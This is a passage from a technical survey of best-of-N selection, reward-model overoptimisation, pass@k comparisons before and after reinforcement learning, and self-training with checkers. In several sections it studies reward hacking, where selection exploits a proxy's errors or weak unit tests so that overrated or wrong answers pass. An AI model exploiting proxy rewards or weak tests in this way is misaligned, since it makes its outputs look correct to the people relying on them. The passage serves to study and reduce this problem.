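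A simple model explains the slow growth. Suppose $m$ comparisons show which of the compared answers are best, but nothing about other answers. The comparisons include at most $2m$ answers, and a share $s$ of them suits a given prompt. Choosing the best of $2sm$ normally distributed rewards gives a gain of at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2sm)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The same theory suggests letting the KL divergence grow with $\log m$, so N can grow roughly in proportion to $m$.

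Real reward models do generalise to new answers, so the close fit doesn't prove that this is the mechanism. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log m$ fitted almost as well. The experiment also used the gold model to find the best N for each proxy, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do.

### How much best-of-N can lose

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-N can fall short of a better distribution of answers, $\pi^*$. They call the shortfall in average true reward the regret. Let $C$ be the coverage coefficient defined earlier for $\pi^*$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is large enough compared with $C$, the regret is at most a constant times

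$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term comes from failing to find good answers. Some answers may be more than $K$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the base model, and best-of-N can't produce these often enough if $N$ is much smaller than $K$. But the ratio of the two probabilities averages $C$ under $\pi^*$, so these answers make up at most $C/K$ of what $\pi^*$ returns. Setting $K = N/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gives the first term.

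The second term comes from the proxy's errors. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the size of the error on answer $y$. Its average over the selected answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi_N}{\pi}\,\Delta\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_N}{\pi}\right)^2\right]}\;\varepsilon \le \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because best-of-N increases any answer's probability by at most a factor of N. The error can grow this much because the proxy may be accurate on typical answers but badly wrong on a few rare ones, and selection makes those rare answers common.

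The table shows the two terms for $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| N | Good answers not found | Errors in the proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest near N = 440. These figures leave out the constant, so only the shape of the curve is meaningful. Rewards can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 at N = 10,000 guarantees nothing.

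Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which show that the problem comes from best-of-N itself and not just from a loose analysis. For any N, there are cases with good coverage in which best-of-N has regret of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even the best choice of N can't guarantee regret below order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. By contrast, the limit for all methods, regardless of computation, is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. If the proxy's error fell by a factor of 1,000, that limit would fall by the same factor, but the guarantee for best-of-N would improve only by a factor of 100.

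Best-of-N does better if no answer's probability under $\pi^*$ is a large multiple of its probability under the base model. With a well-chosen N, the regret then matches the general limit up to a logarithmic factor. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition, because $\pi^*$ can be the base model restricted to its correct answers. If the base model is correct with probability $p$, this makes each correct answer $1/p$ times as likely as before.

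### A remedy that limits how far selection can go

In best-of-N, a single number controls both the chance of finding good answers and the exposure to the proxy's errors. InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two. It uses N for the search and a second parameter, $\beta$, for caution:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them with the proxy $\hat r$.
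2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(0, (\hat r(y) - \lambda)/\beta)$ over those answers equals 1.
3. Use that expression as the weight $w(y)$ of each answer. Answers that score below the cutoff get a weight of zero.
4. Draw new answers one at a time, and accept each with probability $w(y)/W$, where $W$ is the weight of an answer with the highest possible score. Return the first accepted answer.
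5. If the program accepts none of N new answers, return one more sample from the base model.

The method approximately multiplies each answer's base probability by its weight. No weight can exceed $W$, which is about $1/\beta$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. So a rare, overrated answer stays fairly rare no matter how many samples the program draws.

In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, $\beta = 0.05$ gives a cutoff of 0.45. Correct answers get a weight of 8.9 and overrated ones 10.9, so the method returns a correct answer 89% of the time and an overrated one 11%. These shares don't change as N grows, whereas best-of-N returns a correct answer 73% of the time at its peak. The example suits the method, because the correct answers score almost as high as the overrated ones and are ten times as common. Even here, a $\beta$ of 0.001 raises the cutoff to 0.9, and the method then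 returns only overrated answers.

The weights come from maximising the average proxy reward minus a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in each answer's relative probability. A KL penalty would make the weights exponential in the reward. The largest weight could then be around $e^{1/\beta}$, so rejection sampling would take about that many draws.

With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, the regret is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, the best order any method can achieve. For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. But developers usually know neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$, so they have to tune $\beta$.

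Huang and colleagues compared Best-of-N, using 8,192 samples, with InferenceTimePessimism, using up to 8,192. They drew the samples from a pool of about 20,000 answers per question from each base model. The table shows the percent change in accuracy compared with a single sample from Mistral-7B, for each of four reward models used as the proxy.

| Proxy (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
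|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With the weakest proxy, best-of-N did worse than a single sample, while pessimism did slightly better than one. Best-of-N clearly outperformed pessimism on GSM8K when it used the strongest proxy. For one question that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so a large N was safe and pessimism only discarded useful information.

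The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best $\beta$ for each case but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly when N is well chosen. This agrees with their theory, since each answer to these questions is either right or wrong.

Other remedies make the choice less extreme. Soft best-of-N draws one of the N answers at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. Khalaf and colleagues tune its temperature by finding the turning point on examples that have both proxy and true rewards. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn images and instructions into actions. Larger N increasingly favoured candidates whose scores were too high. Soft selection among 75 candidates helped modestly, but no single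 temperature was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead uses techniques from curiosity-driven exploration to apply pessimism, and leaves the reward model unchanged.

### When the goal is to win comparisons

Sriraman and Block argue that Huang and colleagues judge best-of-N by the wrong measures. Squared error depends on the size of the proxy rewards, but best-of-N uses only their order. Reward models also usually learn from pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues explain that such data can determine only the differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward would fit the data equally well.

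Sriraman and Block therefore measure the proxy's error as the chance that it ranks two base-model answers differently from the true reward, counting a tie in only one of the rankings as half an error. They measure success by the win rate against the base model under the true reward. If $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$ is the pairwise error, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

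$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}) + E_K, \qquad K = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pair}})}.$$

Here $E_K$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ gives to answers in excess of $K$ times their base probability. It shrinks as N grows, while the first term increases. There is also a proof that every method has cases in which its shortfall is at least on the order of the smallest value of $K\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} + E_K$ over all $K$. Best-of-N matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen.

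The two papers are consistent with each other. The cases where best-of-N does badly on average reward involve rare, exceptionally good answers. Suppose it returns an answer with a true reward of 0.6 and misses one with a reward of 1. The loss in average reward is 0.4. But if only one base-model answer in 1,000 has a reward above 0.6, the loss in win rate is at most 0.001.

The two results rest on different assumptions, and neither assumption implies the other. A proxy with a tiny squared error can still rank many pairs wrongly if their true rewards are nearly equal, and a proxy that ranks almost every pair correctly can still cause a large loss in average reward. Win rate is a sensible measure for chat or creative writing, where people mostly compare answers. It is less suitable when a few answers are much worse than the rest, because it reflects only their rank, not the harm they do. When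 answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average reward agree, and well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal on both.

A large N still hurts under the new measures. In the example with overrated answers, the pairwise error is about 1.1%. Ignoring its constant, the first term of the bound passes 1 at about 20 samples, so the bound guarantees nothing from there on, although accuracy in the example is still rising. Many learned reward models have higher pairwise error rates, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the risk grows with N than for choosing N.

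Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant that avoids the decline. The program returns a random answer from the top $N/M$, for a fixed $M$, instead of the single top answer. With N = 1,000 and $M = 20$, it picks at random from the best 50. This multiplies no answer's probability by much more than $M$, so drawing more samples only locates the top 5% more precisely. In the example, that top 5% is made up of the 1% of answers that are overrated and 4% that are correct, so accuracy settles at 80%. With $M = 9$ it would be 90%, and with $M = 100$ it would be close to zero.

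The developer still has to choose $M$, which is as difficult as choosing N in ordinary best-of-N, but a good choice of $M$ stays good however many samples are drawn. Sriraman and Block prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than their variant on win rate, but they report no experiments with either method. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a developer can tune N.

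### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Unit tests accept or reject an answer instead of scoring it, so a program can keep sampling until one passes. If the tests miss some errors, however, an accepted answer may be wrong. Suppose the model is correct with probability $p$, and the checker accepts every correct answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. A sample is then correct and accepted with probability $p$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The accuracy of accepted answers is

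$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $f = 0.1$, the accuracy of accepted answers is $0.05/0.145$, or 34%. N doesn't appear in the formula, because the first answer to pass is no more likely to be correct than any other answer that passes. More samples only raise the chance that at least one answer passes, from 14.5% with one sample to 79% with ten. Reducing $f$ to 0.01 would raise the accuracy of accepted answers to 84%. An exact proof checker has $f = 0$, so every answer it accepts is correct.

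If the checker also rejects some correct answers, the first $p$ in the formula and the $p$ below it shrink in the same proportion, so accuracy falls. When false acceptances are rare, accuracy falls only slightly, and the main effect is that the program needs more samples.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) measured this ceiling on Python problems. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the checker, and much larger hidden test suites to decide whether accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, even unlimited sampling could not match the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o.

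Weaker models' accepted programs are less often correct, and the formula predicts much of this gap even if every model's wrong programs pass the tests equally often. If 10% of wrong programs pass ($f = 0.1$), accepted answers are 98% accurate for a model that is right 80% of the time ($p = 0.8$) and 81% accurate for one that is right 30% of the time ($p = 0.3$), because the weaker model submits more wrong programs for each correct one. The suggestion that weaker models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests may therefore explain only part of the gap. Most of the observed gap also came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

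The accuracy of accepted answers over a set of problems can fall as N grows, even if accuracy on each problem stays constant. Suppose half the problems are easy, with $p = 0.9$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.01$, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers to both. With one sample per problem, most accepted answers are to easy problems, and 89% of accepted answers are correct. With 50 samples, nearly every hard problem also has an accepted answer, usually a wrong one, and overall accuracy drops to 54%.

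Whether this matters depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If it is no worse, the extra samples still help, because they produce a few more correct answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the average benefit per problem in this example is 0.40 with one or two samples and falls towards 0.08 as N grows.

Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real samples, with up to 200 attempts per problem. They assumed that a wrong program did up to eight times as much harm as a correct one did good. Once they counted this harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they ignored the cost of computation. For some weak models it was zero, so a developer would do better not to use the model. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones also followed the requested naming and formatting rules less well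 than programs that passed both.

The same errors enter the training data when a developer fine-tunes a model on accepted answers. With $p = 0.05$ and $f = 0.1$, about two-thirds of the accepted examples would be wrong, and collecting more of them would not change that share.

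## Whether the improved model solves problems the original could not

A model that scores higher after training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only need fewer attempts at problems it could already solve. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by comparing pass@k before and after training, for k from one into the hundreds or thousands. If training has only moved probability onto answers the base model already gave, the trained model should lead at small k and the base model should catch up at large k. If training has also made some correct answers rarer, the base model may overtake it at large k.

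Suppose a base model gives the correct answer to an easy problem 30% of the time, more often than any other answer. On a hard problem, it gives the correct answer 2% of the time and one particular wrong answer 95% of the time. A developer then applies the KL-regularised update described earlier, with a penalty weak enough to multiply the odds of the rewarded answers by 21. Rewarding the majority answer raises accuracy on the easy problem to 90% but lowers it on the hard one to 0.1%. Rewarding the answers that an exact checker accepts raises accuracy to 90% on the easy problem and 30% on the hard one. The table shows pass@k averaged over the two problems.

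| k | Base model | Trained on majority answers | Trained with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% | 60% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% | 88% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% | 100% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 61% | 100% |

The base model overtakes the model trained on majority answers at k = 7, but it only catches up with the one trained on the checker's verdicts. With an exact checker, the ideal update from verdicts raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem the base model ever solves, so it can't lower pass@k at any k. If the base model does overtake a model trained on correct verdicts, the cause must therefore be a difference between real training and the ideal update. For example, real training uses only a few samples per problem and changes parameters that all problems share.

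### The crossovers of 2025

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossovers in many models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The mathematics models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on tests such as MATH500 and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Results for programming and problems with images followed the same pattern.

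The trained models also solved few problems that the base models missed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of them.

Longer training widened the gap. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that were not in its training data.

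| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

However, the crossover did not always occur in the same experiments. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on this model. At k = 256, three matched or slightly beat the base model on the 821 problems, and all six slightly beat it on MATH500.

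*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 samples. These problems were not very hard, though, since a single sample from the base model was correct 23.5% of the time.

ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, reached the opposite conclusion. It trained a model on a wide range of tasks with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, and it periodically replaced that reference model so that training could move further from the base model. According to Strozzi's *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), ProRL raised pass@k at every k, and the trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved, including graph-colouring problems larger than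 any in the training data.

### A stricter test of the crossovers

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that the pass@k values for neighbouring k come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires the trained model to be significantly ahead of the original at some k and significantly behind it at a larger one, using error bands that hold for all k at once.

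Yang applied the test to nine public models on 1,000 problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for running many tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. In the raw data, the base model overtook the improved model in all four cases, at k between 25 and 74, but only the 7-billion-parameter pair met the criterion. The failures to meet it are weak evidence against the crossovers, because the test often misses small ones. For ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yang estimated the test had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossover of the size in the data.

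The token limit can change the result, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31% of the base model's answers hit the limit, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was trained from it. DeepScaleR stayed ahead at every k up to 64. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, far fewer of the base model's answers hit the limit, and the base model significantly overtook DeepScaleR.

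Yang then used the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed significant crossovers, and two with 7 billion did not. DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead of its base model at k = 1 and 2.0 points behind at k = 128, crossing over somewhere between k = 11 and k = 61. The ProRL model also fell behind its base model, somewhere between k = 12 and k = 63. This doesn't refute ProRL's claim to have solved new problems, because that claim rested largely on puzzles rather than competition mathematics.

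The losses came from a small minority of problems. In 128 attempts, DeepScaleR failed to solve 33 problems that its base model had solved, but it solved 12 that the base model had missed. Without those 33 problems, DeepScaleR would have stayed ahead of the base model at every k. Removing the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved did not have this effect, so the losses don't reflect a general decline on hard problems.

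Problems that were equally hard for the base model could have very different results after training. The base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. The ProRL model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the problems that it or DeepScaleR no longer solved, more than half of the attempts typically reached the same wrong answer. Yang gave the ProRL model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, and it still reached the right answer only 17% of the time. This pattern resembles the majority-label column in the example above, even though the training rewards were based on the true answers.

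### Self-training with an exact interpreter

Strozzi looked for a crossover in a simpler form of self-improvement, in which a model only fine-tunes on its own correct answers. Each task gives examples of a change to a piece of text, such as a name, date or email address. The model has to write a program, in a small purpose-built language, that makes the same change. To create a task, a generator picks a random program and runs it on random inputs, so correct examples take almost no effort to produce. An interpreter runs each program the model writes and compares the output with the expected text, character by character.

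The starting model was Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to write programs with up to three components. In each round, it was given two examples per task and wrote several programs. Strozzi kept the programs that also gave the right output on examples the model had not been shown, and trained the next model on them. No larger model was used, and the training data never included the hidden programs behind the tasks. The tests used 200 easy tasks with up to three components and 200 hard ones with up to four.

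| Tasks | Samples per task | Base model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0% | 51.5% | 53.0% |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0% | – | 61.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5% | – | 52.5% |

The base model overtakes the trained one between 8 and 64 samples. Strozzi repeated the training four times, and each time the base model was ahead at 64 samples on both sets, by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200. Self-training also flattened the pass@k curve. On the easy tasks, going from 8 samples to 64 added 22 points for the base model but only 8.5 for the trained one. Averaged over the four runs, pass@8 on the easy tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round of training but only 1.9 in the second.

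A likely cause of these results is that easier tasks contribute more of the training data. A task the model solves in 30% of its attempts yields 15 times as many correct programs as one it solves in 2%. Wrong labels can't be the cause, because the interpreter makes no mistakes. In the training data, the average number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1, but this added variety did not keep the model's own answers varied enough to preserve its coverage. The experiment covers one small model, one invented language and two rounds of training, so longer training could turn out differently.

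### Losing rare answers, and a way to keep them

Reinforcement learning can make answers much less varied. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO under four settings, and the average number of different final answers in 256 attempts at a problem fell from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4. On 3,000 new problems, all four models fell behind the base model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, though a gap this small could be chance. A fifth model, fine-tuned on reference solutions, gave 8.6 different answers per problem and was still 24 problems ahead of the base model at k = 4,096. But those solutions came from outside the model, so this was not self-improvement.

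He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found a related problem in GRPO when training a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proof checker accepts only valid proofs. They ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability under the base model. Training usually raised the probability of the likelier proofs but rarely that of the least likely ones. Raising pass@512 depends on making these rare proofs more probable, because a theorem that the model already proves in half its attempts will almost certainly have a proof among 512 samples.

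The unlikeliness reward gives more credit to rarer correct proofs. The program draws 32 attempts per theorem and ranks them from most to least probable. A correct attempt receives a reward of 0.75 if it ranks first, rising to almost 1 if it ranks last, and a wrong attempt receives nothing. During one pass through 9,600 training theorems, the unchanged base model proved 7,707 and ordinary GRPO proved 7,860. The best version with the new reward proved 8,065, though it also used a stronger KL penalty and two updates per batch instead of one.

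In a larger run, the revised method raised pass@128 on 200 held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek's own version of the model, trained with GRPO but without the unlikeliness reward, reached 87.5%. So even ordinary reinforcement learning with a proof checker can raise pass@128 above the original model's.

Penalising wrong answers may preserve diversity better than rewarding correct ones. *CoRPO* (2025) cites an experiment in which training only on penalties for wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while training only on rewards for correct answers reduced diversity. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also learns only from correct answers, because it discards the wrong ones.

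### What pass@k leaves out

At large k, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Lucky guesses help the base model more because its answers are more varied. Some of the coverage that training appears to remove may therefore have come from lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. Guessing doesn't account for most of the base model's successes on GSM8K, but the AIME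 sample is too small to conclude much from.

A weak checker inflates pass@k in a similar way. In Strozzi's experiment, the base model had 64 attempts at each easy task. It wrote a program that fitted the two visible examples for 79% of the tasks, but one that also worked on the hidden examples for only 68%. Checking only the visible examples would have overstated pass@64 by 11 points.

A model that scores zero on a problem may still be able to solve it. For example, a model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has about a 7.5% chance of failing 128 times in a row. A language model assigns every possible text some probability, so unlimited sampling would eventually produce any solution. It is therefore more useful to ask whether training makes a solution likely to appear within a practical number of samples.

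The value of a rare success depends on whether anyone can recognise it. A proof checker can pick out a correct proof that a model produces once in 1,000 attempts, so the only drawback is the extra computation. But if a model gives good medical advice once in 1,000 attempts, a user without a reliable test can't identify it, and a majority vote would discard it. That user gains more from a higher pass@1 than they lose from the reduced coverage.

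### What an external checker adds

A self-reward adds no information about which answers are correct, but an outside signal does. Each accept or reject verdict from that signal provides at most one bit. If a model can't tell beforehand which of its attempts at a problem are right, it gains a full bit per verdict when half of them are right. When only one in 1,000 is right, it gains about 0.011 bits per verdict on average, because nearly every verdict is an expected rejection.

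The information doesn't have to come from human labels. He et al., who studied training on majority answers, also describe methods that reward a model for predicting how existing text continues. The text supplies the right answer, and the model's confidence doesn't affect it.

A checker still can't accept an answer that the model never writes. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of batches of 16 attempts contain no success. Every attempt in those batches gets the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. An external checker therefore removes the limit on information, but coverage still limits what the model can learn in a single round. Over many rounds the model's distribution changes, so an answer that was very rare at the start can become common enough to appear in a batch.

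Partial credit makes rare solutions much easier to find. Suppose a solution needs two independent steps, and the model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts. If the checker accepts only complete solutions, the model needs about a million attempts to get its first reward. That drops to about 1,000 if the checker also rewards the first step. Once training has made that step reliable, the model needs about 1,000 more attempts to find the complete solution.

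*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The puzzles use a programming language invented for the study, so models could not have seen solutions in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. For 100 test puzzles, that would put its average success rate below about one in 4,000.

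Training with GRPO failed when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the share of tests that each program passed. After about 100 steps this reward stopped rising, and fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The researchers then rewarded only programs that passed every test. The share that did so stayed below 1% for roughly another 450 steps before rising suddenly to nearly 100%.

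This is the strongest evidence here that training can take a model well beyond what its base model could do in practice. However, the unit tests supplied outside information at every step, so it doesn't show that a self-reward could do the same. On a separate set of tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and some combinations of skills they had practised separately, but they did much worse on problems that required a different kind of solution.

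### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers can also begin with easier problems and move to harder ones as the model improves. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse this for a model that repeatedly fine-tunes on its own verified answers. With $n$ questions and accuracy $x$, about $nx$ answers pass the checker. A more accurate model therefore gets more training data from the same questions. Leaving out some small terms, their lower bound on accuracy after the next round is

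$$F(x) = 1 - \gamma - \frac{b}{\sqrt{x}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of unusually hard questions and $b$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

With $\gamma = 0.05$ and $b = 0.15$, a model that starts at 20% accuracy is guaranteed to reach 61%, 76% and 78% after one, two and three rounds, and further rounds add almost nothing. A model that starts at 2% has no guarantee, because too few of its answers pass. For these values of $\gamma$ and $b$, the guarantee requires a starting accuracy above about 2.6%.

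Training on easier problems first can bring a model above that threshold. Suppose the model solves 20% of the easy problems and 1% of the hard ones, and its accuracy on the easy set is never more than 20 times its accuracy on the hard set. Training on the easy problems until accuracy reaches 78% then guarantees at least 3.9% on the hard ones, which is enough to start training on them directly. Liu, Dong and colleagues prove that such a curriculum can have a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture if the levels differ moderately in difficulty and the model sees enough questions. Their experiments on a graph-based reasoning task and on mathematics problems agree with the theory.

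However, the theory assumes that the ratio between accuracies at neighbouring levels stays within fixed limits throughout training, which means that progress on easy problems carries over to hard ones. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is reasonable when the hard problems extend or combine familiar skills, but not when they need a new idea.

A model can also reach rare solutions by combining parts of different attempts. If it gets each half of a solution right in 1% of its attempts, independently, it gets both right only once in 10,000. Yet 500 attempts would contain about five with a correct first half and five with a correct second half. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) splice attempts together this way in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*. They also have the model divide the task into smaller goals, each with its own check, to identify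 the parts worth keeping.

GRPO lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 4.0% to 2.1% on questions that require several facts in sequence. Xu and colleagues report that training on the solutions their search found improved models on difficult tasks where GRPO failed. The search used the correct answers from the training data to decide which complete solutions to keep, so it still relied on outside information.

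## Gains that come from decoding settings, format or weak baselines

A model can score higher after best-of-N selection or self-training even if choosing between answers contributed nothing. Its earlier score may have been low because of the temperature, the prompt or the way researchers extracted its final answers. Many kinds of training correct such problems as a side effect.

### Why sampling at temperature 1 is a weak baseline

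Sampling at temperature 1 occasionally picks a token to which the model assigns a very low probability. Suppose that at each step of a 500-token solution, one bad token has a probability of 0.1% and would ruin the solution. The chance of avoiding it at every step is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. Lowering the temperature to 1/2 cuts the risk per step to about one in a million and raises the success rate to 99.95%.

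Best-of-N by log-probability, power sampling and fine-tuning on likely answers all make the output less random, and that could be enough to beat sampling at temperature 1. Greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling are fairer baselines because they also reduce randomness, but without extra compute or comparing whole answers. In Tomihari and Sato's MATH500 results, lowering the temperature alone gave most of the gain from power sampling. The best decoding setting varies with the model and the task, so researchers need to tune it for both the original and the improved model, ideally on questions not used in the evaluation.

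Low-temperature decoding is also a form of sharpening. If a best-of-N gain disappears when low-temperature decoding is the baseline, the result is still compatible with the sharpening account, but drawing N answers and choosing one was unnecessary.

### Training on answers that nobody selected

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-Instruct on its own code solutions without selecting the best ones. They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems at temperature 1.6. They drew each token from the 20 likeliest, narrowed to the top tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. They discarded empty answers and single-line stubs but did not run or check any code. The model's accuracy on the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

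The original model's accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature tested, so changing the temperature did not reproduce this gain. Five other models improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points, although 2.1 points is only about three problems. The main model did not lose variety either. Its pass@5 on hard problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, a larger gain than in single-sample accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, but many wrong ones have a little probability. At a "fork", several tokens begin different workable approaches. A low temperature makes wrong tokens less likely at locks but reduces variety at forks, while a high temperature increases variety at forks but makes errors more likely at locks.

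Suppose a program has 100 locks and one fork. At each lock, the right token has probability 0.98 and twenty wrong tokens have probability 0.001 each. At the fork, the model assigns probability 0.8 to a poor approach and 0.2 to the one that works.

| Temperature | All locks right | Working approach chosen | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 81% | 14% | 11% |
| 1 | 13% | 20% | 3% |

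No temperature gives a success rate much above 11%. If training removed the wrong tokens at the locks, the model would succeed 20% of the time at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 2. Truncation at answer time would also solve this simple example. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can't solve the problem in real programs, because the same truncation rule has to work at every position. Their tests of the original model support this argument because they already used truncation, but the tests mainly varied the temperature.

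A further test used training solutions sampled at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no code, and others turned into gibberish partway through. The model trained on them still reached 48.1%, so correct training examples can't be the main source of the gain. This figure is somewhat too high because it comes from the best combination of checkpoint and temperature. The theory also doesn't fully explain the gain, since a model that learned untruncated samples perfectly would behave like the original at a higher temperature. The gain must therefore come from imperfect learning, from a temperature not tried on the original model, or partly from picking the best result.

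A study that trains a model on selected answers and compares it only with the base model can credit selection with gains that training on unselected answers would also have produced. In the SFT-Sharpening experiment, for instance, the comparison with greedy decoding controls for a simple temperature effect but not for the effect of training on unselected answers.

### When training on a model's own samples changes it

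Fine-tuning on a model's own answers doesn't have to change the model on average. If the program samples exactly from the model's distribution, the expected direction of the first update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

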